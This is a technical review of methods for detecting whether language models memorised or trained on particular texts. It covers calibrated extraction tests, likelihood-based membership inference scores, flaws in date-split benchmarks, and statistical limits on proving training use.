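Suppose a tester compares a candidate passage with 19 control passages of unseen text. The tester calculates a generation probability for each of the 20, using the same model, decoding rule and kind of prompt. If the candidate is also unseen text of the same kind, all 20 passages are equally likely to score highest, so the candidate has a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. A tester who calls a candidate memorised only if it beats all 19 controls will therefore wrongly flag unseen candidates 5% of the time.

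This is a conformal test, a standard statistical method that relies only on ranks. For N controls, the candidate's p-value is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A candidate that beats all 19 controls has a p-value of 1/20, or 5%. If one control scores as high, the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. To turn this into a threshold:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α, before looking at any scores.
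2. Multiply α by N + 1 and round down to a whole number, K.
3. Set the threshold at the K-th highest control score.
4. Call the candidate memorised only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

An unseen candidate passes only if it ranks among the top K of the N + 1 scores, which happens with probability at most K / (N + 1). With 5,000 controls and an α of 0.1%, K is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score and the false-positive rate is at most 5/5,001. If α is below 1/5,001, K is zero and no candidate can pass, so a test that strict needs more controls.

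In the "repeat after me" experiment, a passage scores 1 if the model repeats it and 0 otherwise. More than 2,100 of the 3,000 controls score 1, so the threshold is 1 at any reasonable α. No candidate can score higher than that, so the tester makes no claim of memorisation. The tester doesn't have to notice that the prompt contains the answer, because anything that helps the model equally with seen and unseen text also raises the threshold.

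The argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable: if the candidate is unseen text, swapping its score with that of any control leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. To get close to this, the tester has to select the controls in the same way as the candidates, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length. Neither the controls nor near-copies of them must appear in the training data.

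If some supposedly unseen controls were in the training data, their high scores raise the threshold and the test misses memorised text. If the controls are naturally harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test flags text the model has not memorised.

Even with perfect matching, the guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 independently drawn controls and an α of 0.1%, the threshold's true false-positive rate falls between 0.03% and 0.2% in 95% of draws. The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at this level should expect about five false positives.

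### Wikipedia before and after the cutoff

OLMo 2 32B has a public training corpus, so Cooper and colleagues could choose candidates they knew were in it. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix.

With greedy decoding and a 10-token suffix, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive floor, the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can support for this test, was 1.84%, about a quarter of the reproduction rate. With a 50-token suffix, the model reproduced 0.74%, but the floor fell to 0.04%. That lower floor came from a single matching control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

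With a suffix of a single token, the model matched 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. Cooper and colleagues criticise several recent studies for counting short matches without comparing them with controls. One of these studies counts runs of as few as five words, while the usual 50 tokens come to about 37 words.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes-or-no result, so it has no threshold to adjust. Cooper and colleagues therefore also calculated each suffix's generation probability under top-k decoding with k = 40, and set a separate threshold for each suffix length. They define the calibrated memorisation rate as the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate. The table gives the results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and also expresses each threshold as a geometric mean probability per token.

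| Suffix length | Threshold | Average per token | Training passages above it | Calibrated memorisation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.16% | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 0.79 | 2.74% | 2.64% |

The 10-token suffixes are far easier to reproduce, but they provide evidence of memorisation for fewer passages. Some unseen 10-token suffixes are almost certain to follow from their prefixes, so a training suffix needs an even higher probability to be distinguishable from unseen text. Unseen 50-token suffixes almost always contain a few tokens that are hard to predict, so a training suffix of that length can be distinguishable with an average token probability of 79%.

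A text published after the cutoff is not necessarily unseen, because it can contain older text. Twelve of the 5,000 controls did, and ten of those twelve had scores near the top. With the threshold set at the highest control score, the strictest possible setting, removing the twelve raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The comparison also helps show whether larger models memorise more. They reproduce more training text, but they also predict unseen text better, so some of the increase might not be due to memorisation. Setting a separate threshold for each model, using the same cleaned controls, removes that advantage. Under plain sampling from the full vocabulary, the calibrated rates at a target false-positive rate of 0.1% were 2.74% for OLMo 2 7B, 3.68% for 13B and 3.70% for 32B. At 1%, they were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%. Larger models therefore seem to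 memorise more, although there is no clear difference between the two largest at the strictest target, 0.1%.

These results are strong evidence about how long and short suffixes compare, since both used the same passages. The exact rates depend more on the assumption that entries from 2024 are as predictable as earlier ones. If the newer entries cover people and events that the model's training data covers less, they may score lower for that reason alone, and the calibrated rates would be too high.

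### Books and their sequels

An author asking about one particular book needs a closer comparison than a false-positive rate for Wikipedia passages. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Books3, which was part of Llama 3.1's training data, with later books by the same authors. All four later books came out after the model's December 2023 cutoff. Two are from the same series as their paired book, so they share characters and parts of the plot as well as the author's style.

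The researchers scored both books in each pair with the overlapping 100-token windows of their earlier books study. They then looked at the highest-scoring windows in the later book and removed quotations from older sources, but removed nothing from the earlier book. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. The researchers used Claude to search the web for each passage's source, and a person checked every passage before removing it. They set the threshold at the highest score among the later book's remaining windows, rounded up to the next power of ten.

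The table shows the coverage of each earlier book for Llama 3.1 70B, this time counting every suffix above the matched threshold.

| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Average per token | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 0.38 | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.33 | 31.3% |
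| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.29 | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.33 | Almost none |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage is the product of 50 token probabilities with a geometric mean of 0.38, which is high for the exact wording of a novel. In Dan Brown's later book, no 50-token stretch of his own prose has a higher probability under the model. More than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* lies within 50-token stretches that do.

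The results do not depend on passages that only just clear the threshold. With thresholds 100,000 times higher, coverage is still 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one window of *Killer Instinct* passes the original threshold, and the scores for the two Joseph Finder books look similar. *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, so this is another example of a model training on a text without detectably memorising it.

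This method has no certified false-positive rate. The windows within a book overlap and are related, so they are not independent controls, and the threshold is the highest score in one other book. A different control book could give a different threshold. Cleaning the control also needs care, because removing a high-scoring window can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. That is a good reason to remove only passages with a verified earlier source, as the researchers did.

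Llama 3.1 has probably also trained on reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it cannot have trained on any for a novel from 2025. This possible difference between the books is harder to remove. Knowing the plot could make some names and events easier to predict, even if the model had not memorised the wording. This seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap, but it might raise some passages above the threshold.

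### Memorised, but out of reach

If a model has a probability of 10⁻²¹ of producing the passage on each attempt, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that scores above the threshold from the matched comparison and that a user could almost certainly obtain within a realistic number of attempts.

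They take 100,000 attempts per passage as an example of a realistic limit. To have a 95% chance of being generated within that limit, a passage needs a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt, or an average of about 0.81 per token. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 12.3% of the text reaches this level, compared with the 68.5% that counts as memorised. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share to 18.7%. In both cases, the user must supply the correct 50 tokens before each passage.

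The boundary also depends on the decoding method. Cooper and colleagues' beam search for near-copies takes about as much computation as 20 random samples per passage. For *The Da Vinci Code*, it recovered exact passages covering 10.4% of the book, including 1.8% that random sampling would not reliably produce in 100,000 attempts. The definition therefore allows any decoding method that takes a comparable amount of computation.

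A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* that could only just be extracted in 100,000 attempts is about 30 million billion times as probable as the threshold set by the later book, which the model had not seen. Luck is a poor explanation for a difference of that size, even though people sometimes dismiss extraction by comparing the model to a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type any text by chance. The books study's minimum of 0.1% was far stricter than it needed to be as evidence of memorisation, but it remains useful for measuring what a user could extract.

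### How much of the challenge remains

The two groups disagree less than one might expect. Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues didn't remove near-duplicates from the text they treated as unseen, so a model's ability to complete it may still reflect memorisation. Liu and colleagues had already found near-copies of every completed text they looked up, and they were mainly criticising the practice of defining membership by n-grams. On the evidence so far, the 40% result is a good argument against that practice but a weak one against using extraction as evidence.

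Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a model forget particular data, and its usual ideal is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. Liu and colleagues removed exact copies of passages and retrained models from scratch, but the models still produced many of those passages. Developers who promise to remove a text's influence therefore need to find its variants as well, and they may need a separate safeguard to suppress particular outputs.

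The deliberately damaged texts are a harder case for the reply. Cooper and colleagues call a text a member if the training data contains a version within some chosen distance, such as a few token edits. A version with half its tokens replaced is well outside any such limit. Under this definition, the target text was never in the training data, but the model plainly learned it from the damaged versions. A high score would then be good evidence that the training data contained information about the text, but it would be wrong to conclude that the data contained a near-duplicate. Liu and colleagues did not produce this effect with natural text, so it matters most when someone has a reason to hide what they trained on.

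### When there is no good control

Some texts have no natural counterpart that the model has not seen. For example, every large model has almost certainly been trained on all of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, so none can serve as an unseen control. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader control in such cases, such as other mysteries that the model has not seen or a wide range of English prose, and stating clearly which control was used. They also suggest taking the strictest threshold from several controls, which would mean using 10⁻²¹ for all four of their pairs of books.

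A broad control supports a weaker conclusion. If a model predicts a Holmes story better than every unseen modern mystery, the tester still has to argue that Victorian prose is not simply easier to predict. The problem is worse for famous quotations, software licences and other formulaic text. As controls for their short-prompt method, Schwarzschild and colleagues used random token strings and sentences from recent news articles, neither of which resembles a famous quotation. They also ran these controls only on Pythia models, while their main results came from other models. Because nobody can fully verify that controls chosen after training match the tested text, some researchers argue that such comparisons cannot bound the false-positive rate at all.

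Another approach keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a target model with a reference model on functions from CraneCode, a filtered and rewritten collection of Python code. A function counts as memorised nearly word for word only if the target model's output closely matches the training version and the reference model's output does not. By this standard, the target model had memorised 0.5% of the functions. For many other functions, the reference model's output also closely matched the training version, either because the code was predictable boilerplate or because the reference model had trained on nearly identical code from other sources. The comparison rightly excludes the boilerplate, but it also excludes functions that both models memorised, so 0.5% may be too low.

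## Likelihood scores for detecting training data and how they were tested

Extraction only works on text that a model has memorised strongly, and a single exposure in training usually changes a text's token probabilities far too little to make it extractable. Many researchers have therefore tried to use token probabilities alone to detect whether a model was trained on a text. Their methods reduce the text's probabilities to a single score.

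The table lists the main scores. In the formulas, ℓᵢ is the log-probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it, and LL(x) is the mean of ℓᵢ over all N tokens of a text x. Papers often give the formulas in terms of the loss, which reverses the sign. In the table, a higher score always counts as evidence of membership.

| Score | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Mean log-likelihood (the loss with its sign flipped) | LL(x) = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ |
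| Zlib ratio | LL(x) / size of x after compression with zlib |
| Min-K% | mean of ℓᵢ over the K% of tokens with the lowest ℓᵢ |
| Min-K%++ | mean of zᵢ = (ℓᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ over the K% of tokens with the lowest zᵢ |
| Surprise score | mean of ℓᵢ over tokens with low entropy and an ℓᵢ among the lowest in the text |
| Neighbourhood comparison | LL(x) − mean LL of several slightly altered copies of x |
| ReCaLL | LL(x after a prefix of known non-members) / LL(x) |
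| Reference ratio | LL(x) under the target model − LL(x) under a reference model |

### Where the trace of training is supposed to lie

Mean log-likelihood gives every token the same weight, so it suits a trace that is spread across the whole text, but it doesn't correct for predictability. The zlib ratio partly corrects for it, using little compute, by dividing the log-likelihood by the text's compressed size under zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict, but it also compresses to a small size, and dividing by a small number lowers the negative score. However, zlib mostly exploits repeated strings of characters, so it can't correct for predictability that comes from grammar or common knowledge. If the log-likelihood is a mean per token, the ratio also moves closer to zero as texts get longer, so the texts being compared should be similar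 in length.

Min-K% scores a text by its least likely tokens. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed that unseen text tends to contain a few outlier words with very low probabilities, and that text from the training data is less likely to. They tried five values of K and chose 20%. The ferry sentence at the start of this report fits this idea, since most of its gain came from "Arran" and "dawn".

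A token can have a low probability because the model gave a different token a high probability, or because it spread the probability over many tokens. Min-K%++ (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by comparing each token's probability with those of the alternatives at its position. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) defines μᵢ as the average log-probability of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and σᵢ as the standard deviation of those log-probabilities. The theoretical argument for Min-K%++ is that training implicitly minimises a measure of the curvature of the log-likelihood. Strongly negative curvature indicates a peak, so training texts should tend to lie near peaks.

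The surprise score uses the same distinction in a simpler way. In *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens*, Zhang and Wu (2024) keep only the tokens where the model was confident and wrong. They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. They hypothesise that the true tokens at these positions still have higher probabilities in training text than in unseen text.

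Neighbourhood comparison relies on the assumption that training on a text raises the likelihood of its exact wording more than that of close alternatives. The tester uses a second language model to replace a few words in the text, then measures how much the log-likelihood falls under the model being tested. According to *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023), this method can outperform comparison with a reference model trained on data that an attacker could realistically obtain.

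*ReCaLL* (2024) scores a text by the ratio of its log-likelihood when known non-members are placed before it to its log-likelihood alone. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) explains the intuition that such a prefix tends to lower the likelihood of members more than that of non-members. A member whose mean log-likelihood falls from −2.0 to −2.3 scores 1.15, while a text that stays at −2.5 scores 1.

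The reference ratio makes no assumption about which tokens matter. It subtracts the text's predictability under another model and attributes the rest to training on that text. But any other difference between the two models also affects the score. If the target model trained on more legal documents than the reference model, it will probably have a higher ratio on unseen legal documents.

All of these scores need token probabilities, which testers of text-only systems have to estimate from repeated samples.

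### Two texts and two answers

Suppose an auditor has two texts of ten tokens each and believes one of them was in the training data. In text A, nine tokens have a log-probability of −0.5 and one has −6. In text B, all ten have −1.2.

| Score | Text A | Text B | More likely member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean log-likelihood | −1.05 | −1.2 | A |
| Min-20% | −3.25 | −1.2 | B |

Min-20% averages the two lowest token log-probabilities, which in text A are −6 and −0.5. The scores conflict because of one token, and that token's log-probability alone isn't enough to determine which score is right.

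A log-probability of −6 is a probability of about 0.25%. Suppose the model gave 99% to one token at that position and 0.25% to each of four others, including the true one. Then μ is −0.07, σ is 0.60 and the true token's Min-K%++ value is about −10, which counts strongly against membership. Suppose instead that the model gave 2.5% to each of 20 tokens and 0.25% to each of 200 others, including the true one, as it might before a person's name. Then μ is −4.84, σ is 1.15 and the value is only −1. The surprise score would count the true token in the first case, where the entropy is 0.07, and ignore it in the second, where the entropy is 4.84, if the entropy cut-off were 2, as in an illustration by Zhang and Wu.

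Using a reference model could change the conclusion again. If it gives text A a mean of −1.00 and text B a mean of −1.50, the reference ratios are −0.05 and +0.30. Text B then looks more like the member, although the target model predicts it less well.

### Early success on benchmarks split by date

To measure how well a score works, researchers need texts they know were in a model's training data (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). Shi and colleagues built the WikiMIA benchmark from Wikipedia pages about events. The members are 394 pages from before 2017, which many models had trained on. The non-members are 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards, which models released earlier could not have trained on.

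Across five models, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. In a second test, on GPT-3, the members were excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised, and the non-members were excerpts from 50 books first published in 2023. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88 on this test. Shi and colleagues then applied the threshold from this test to 100 books from Books3. For nearly 90% of the books, Min-K% flagged more than half of the excerpts as members.

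Zhang and colleagues report that a later score, Min-K%++, beat the next-best method on WikiMIA by 6.2 to 10.5 percentage points of AUC. But in all of these tests, the members were older than the non-members. A score that only detected the age of a text would also have done well, and it would have flagged the Books3 titles, all of which predate 2023.

### What happened when only membership differed

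Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five of the scores on data without this age difference. They used Pythia models, which were trained on a public corpus called the Pile, excluding its test split. For seven kinds of text, they took members from the training split and non-members from the test split, and they released these samples as a benchmark called MIMIR.

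Most scores were close to chance. Across the whole Pile, AUCs for the largest model (12 billion parameters) ranged from 0.511 for neighbourhood comparison to 0.558 for the reference ratio. GitHub code was the only individual domain where any score reached 0.6 on any model.

They then kept the same members and changed the non-members. The table shows the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with three sets of non-members: text from the Pile's test split, text from the part of that split that overlaps little with the training data, and articles written after August 2023.

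| Score | Test split | Test split, low overlap only | Later articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| Reference ratio | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |

The model and the training text are the same in all three columns, so the higher figures come from the choice of non-members. Low overlap means that at most 20% of a text's seven-word sequences also occur in the training data. Ordinary Wikipedia pages from the test split share over 30% of these sequences with the training data, and the later articles share 13.9%. Texts that resemble the training data less are harder for the model to predict, whether or not it trained on them.

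Duan and colleagues give two likely reasons for the near-chance results. First, developers usually train on a huge corpus for about one pass, so most texts have little effect on the model. In a separate set of models, the scores worked better as the number of passes grew. Second, unseen text shares so many phrases with the training data that the distinction between member and non-member is unclear.

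They also edited members slightly and scored them again. When they replaced a single token with a random one, mean log-likelihood flagged none of the edited texts, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members. This is an unusually harsh edit because a random token makes no sense in context. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with similar ones, mean log-likelihood flagged 2.3% to 2.5% of the edited texts at the same threshold, and the reference ratio flagged 4.0% to 8.2%. Someone who tests a lightly edited copy of a training text could easily conclude that the model had never trained on it.

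The reference ratio did best overall, but most of the reference models tested worked poorly. A good reference model has to be trained on the same kind of data as the target but on different documents, which is hard to arrange when every developer collects as much of the web as possible.

Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the exact conditions of the earlier studies, so they left open whether the age difference fully explained those studies' success.

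### Classifiers that ignored the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) provided more evidence in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They tried to separate members from non-members in eight published benchmarks without using the target model. If the two groups were alike, these blind classifiers would do no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5, but they beat the best published attack on every benchmark. The table shows five of the eight.

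| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

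BookMIA is the book test from Shi and colleagues. For WikiMIA, the blind classifier learned which words are typical of members and of non-members. A simpler rule, which called a text a member if it contained no dates from 2023 or later, caught 52.3% of members at the same false-positive rate, more than the best attack. For scientific papers from arXiv, checking whether a paper cited anything from 2022 or later was enough.

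Narrowing the gap in time did not completely remove the problem. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to mention "GPT-4" or to contain the name of a computer-vision conference's template. GPT-4's release and the conference deadline were both that March. However, the blind classifier's lead in this comparison is very small, and both detection rates are low.

Das and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot show whether the attacks detect membership. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attacks, because most of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members, while scores such as Min-K% were not. However, the date rule had no such training either, and it still outperformed the attacks on WikiMIA. A blind classifier's success also doesn't prove that a score contains no information about membership. The near-chance results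 on MIMIR, where members and non-members come from the same source, are stronger evidence of that.

ReCaLL's scores differ widely between the two kinds of benchmark. In a 2026 comparison, its average AUC on WikiMIA is about 0.90. On MIMIR, *ReCaLL* reports an AUC between 0.50 and 0.55 for Wikipedia, general web pages and medical papers. One possible reason is that the prefix used on WikiMIA consists of recent articles, which may make other recent articles easier to predict and so help to separate texts by age.

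MIMIR can bring the flaw back, because it also includes the low-overlap versions. Duan and colleagues said they were not recommending these versions for other researchers' benchmarks. Zhang and Wu still tested the surprise score on them, explaining that the older methods perform better there. They also built a new benchmark from Project Gutenberg that again splits texts by date, with books from an archive collected in 2023 as members and books added after the start of 2024 as non-members. *Gap-K%* (2026), which scores the gap between the true token and the model's top prediction, still tests its method on WikiMIA, along with MIMIR.

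### How well the strongest attack works

The scores might do badly because they are crude, or because one pass of training leaves little for any method to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. It uses many reference models to work out how training on a particular text changes that text's loss:

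1. Collect a large pool of texts and train each reference model on a random half of it. Each text is then in the training data of about half the models.
2. For each text, record its losses under the models that trained on it and, separately, under the models that did not.
3. Measure the text's loss under the target model, and calculate how much more probable that loss is among the first set of losses than among the second. A ratio of 1 gives no evidence either way, and a higher ratio is evidence of membership.

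Because the split is random, members and non-members have the same dates, topics and style on average. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on C4, a public collection of web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. Doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The table shows results after one pass over the data, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that an influential study found makes the best use of a given amount of computation.

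| Parameters | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack clearly beats guessing, but it never reaches 0.7. The lack of a trend with model size surprised the researchers, who suggest that small differences between training runs may partly explain it. When they kept the amount of data fixed instead, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

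AUCs were higher when training departed from the normal single pass over the data. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass, but 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. A model with 140 million parameters had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass and 0.797 after ten.

LiRA's results for individual texts were also unstable, which the average doesn't show. For many texts, the chance that LiRA correctly identified them as members was close to 50%, and the result could change with the order of the training data. Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not members.

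None of those 713 members was realistically extractable. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. Membership inference and extraction can therefore produce very different results for the same text.

Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. This is reasonable, since no outside auditor could train 128 copies of a commercial model on random halves of its data. It is less clear how far the limit applies to much larger models, or to texts that appear many times in a corpus. A weak score may still be useful when an auditor combines it across many documents, as in dataset inference.

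### Hard tokens and fine-tuning

Several papers from 2026 report much higher figures, but they do not all address the same problem. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, combine the idea behind Min-K% with a reference model. Their method, HT-MIA, selects the tokens with the lowest probabilities under the target model and calculates the share that have a higher probability under the target than under the reference model. If 14 of 20 selected tokens do, the score is 0.70. The size of each difference doesn't affect the score, so one extreme token can't dominate it.

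Jawad and colleagues tested this on fine-tuned models, with the same model before fine-tuning as the reference. They split each dataset in half, fine-tuned on one half, and used the other as non-members. This avoids the date problem, but it also makes the task easier than detecting pretraining data, because the fine-tuning dataset is small and the reference model differs from the target only in the training that the test is meant to detect.

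On a set of synthetic clinical notes, with Llama 3.2 1B, HT-MIA had an AUC of 0.735, compared with 0.675 for the ordinary reference ratio. At a false-positive rate of 1%, HT-MIA detected 8.2% of members and the reference ratio detected 2.7%. Detection was much easier on another set of clinical notes, where HT-MIA detected 38.4% of members with Qwen 3 0.6B. The ordinary ratio did better than HT-MIA on film reviews, and two other new attacks also often beat HT-MIA at low false-positive rates.

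The method compares the models token by token, so both have to split text in the same way. With mismatched tokenisers, its results are close to random. Jawad and colleagues think it would also work for pretraining data, but an auditor would then need a comparable model that was not trained on the text in question. Duan and colleagues had the same difficulty with the reference ratio.

### Attention patterns

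*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses a different source of information, the model's attention heads, which determine how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. The method measures how these weights change from layer to layer, and how they shift when the tester drops tokens, replaces them or adds an unrelated prefix. A small neural network then learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate that a text was in the training data. The method targets pretraining data and requires full access to the model's parameters.

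AttenMIA's best results on WikiMIA are close to perfect, with an AUC of 0.996 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. But a word-based classifier caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members without using the model. AttenMIA's classifier also learns from labelled examples, so it could learn to recognise a text's age from the way the model processes it. The baselines Zaree and colleagues list are all attacks on the model, so they don't show how much of the result is due to the texts' age.

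On MIMIR, AttenMIA's reported 55% improvement over ReCaLL is probably based on results from two different versions of the benchmark. With Pythia 6.9B, AttenMIA has an AUC of 0.97 on medical papers, but plain perplexity has an AUC of 0.70 in the same comparison, while Duan and colleagues found about 0.50 for perplexity on the natural test split. This suggests that Zaree and colleagues used the low-overlap version for most of the methods. Their figures for ReCaLL, however, match those in *ReCaLL* to two decimal places on the four kinds of text that can be compared, and mean log-likelihood in *ReCaLL* is close to chance on three of those four. Attention may well contain information about membership that token probabilities lack, but showing this would require a test on the natural split.

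### Active reconstruction

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, train the model further, whereas the other methods measure it as it is. They do this on the theory that a model's weights contain traces of training data that its ordinary output does not show. Their method, ADRA, has a copy of the model generate continuations from the start of each candidate text, and uses reinforcement learning to reward those that resemble the true one. Texts from the original training data should become easier to reconstruct than others.

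Rewarding the model only for matching the true continuation could teach it the text. ADRA therefore compares each output with a pool that contains the true continuation and several continuations from other candidate texts, and rewards the best match. A variant, ADRA+, includes the true continuation more often when an ordinary likelihood score suggests that the text was in the training data.

Yin and colleagues tested both pretraining and fine-tuning data, and their benchmarks differ in how well they control for the age of the text. The table compares ADRA+ with the best of the older likelihood scores on each benchmark.

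| Benchmark | Stage | Non-members | ADRA+ AUC | Best likelihood score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv papers, Olmo 3 | Pretraining | Later papers | 0.924 | 0.711 |
| BookMIA | Pretraining | Later books | 0.784 | 0.633 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Pretraining | Paired versions of articles from the other side of the cutoff | 0.606 | 0.506 |
| AIME competition problems | Fine-tuning | Problems from a later year | 0.859 | 0.783 |
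| Olympiad problems | Fine-tuning | Random half of the same set | 0.705 | 0.703 |

For pretraining data, the most informative row is WikiMIA 2024 Hard, which pairs versions of the same Wikipedia article to keep the difference in age small. ADRA+ improves on the older scores there, but its AUC of 0.606 is far below its results on the arXiv papers and BookMIA. The Olympiad problems are the cleanest test because their members were chosen at random. On these problems, ADRA+ matches the reference ratio without a reference model, which helps when no suitable one exists, but it requires the tested model's weights and a round of reinforcement learning.

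The highest figure in the study, an AUC of 0.984, comes from a test on distillation, in which developers train a student model on another model's answers. The members were reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1, and the non-members were Gemini's responses to the same questions. A method could score well by recognising which model's style the student had picked up, without detecting whether the student had trained on any particular text.

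## Statistical theory: when a test can prove training use

A newspaper that wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on one of the newspaper's articles needs what Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) call a training data proof. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, they argue that ordinary membership inference cannot provide one for a production model, however good its score.

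To show that a false accusation is unlikely, the newspaper needs to know how a model behaves if it has not trained on the article. Zhang and colleagues make this precise with a thought experiment. The developer collects a training set that includes the article, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. Under the null hypothesis, the developer removed it. The false-positive rate is how often the test would flag a model trained without the article.

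To measure that rate, someone would have to train many models without the article. Researchers can do this with small models, as Hayes and colleagues did. For a commercial model, outsiders know neither the full training set nor the exact procedure, and retraining would cost too much even if they did. The newspaper has only one model, so it must estimate the rate another way.

### Three problems with using other texts

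The usual substitute is to run the test on texts known to be absent from the training data and count how many it flags. This measures an average over texts, but the newspaper needs an average over models. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of the models that have not trained on a certain text have a loss of 0 on it and half have a loss of 1, by chance. Every other unseen text has a loss of 1 on all models. A test that flags losses below 0.5 wrongly flags the first text in half of the training runs that exclude it, but the false-positive rate estimated from the other texts is zero. Real texts are unlikely to differ this sharply, although Hayes and colleagues found that the result for an individual text could change with the order of the training data.

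The known non-members may also differ from the text in question. Non-members taken from after the training cutoff are newer than that text, a flaw that undermined WikiMIA. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had not been trained on. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7, although neither was in the training data.

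Comparing texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it reduces the difference between them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this only helps owners of texts from that short period. Developers may also add later data without changing the official cutoff, so some supposed non-members may be members. Or they may have scraped the source months before the cutoff, so that none of the candidates were in the training data and the test cannot find anything.

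Their third objection is that publishing a book changes what else is written on the web, which models also train on. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A copy of the first novel with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter" would not be a fair control, even though she was equally likely to publish it. A model that had trained on Wikipedia, and on nothing from the novels, would still give the real version a higher probability, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would need a model trained on the web as it would have been if Leo Osborne had become famous. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors have used as evidence against OpenAI, doesn't show that the model trained on the book itself.

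### The ranking lemma

These problems disappear if the claimant makes a random choice before publication. The claimant draws a string x uniformly at random from a set X and places it in the text. Later, the claimant ranks the strings in X by the model's loss and makes an accusation only if x is among the k with the lowest loss.

**Lemma.** If the model is independent of the draw, the false-positive rate is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of strings in X.

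**Proof.** For any fixed model, at most k strings can rank in the top k, so a random x is one of them with probability at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every model, so it also holds on average over the models that training might have produced.

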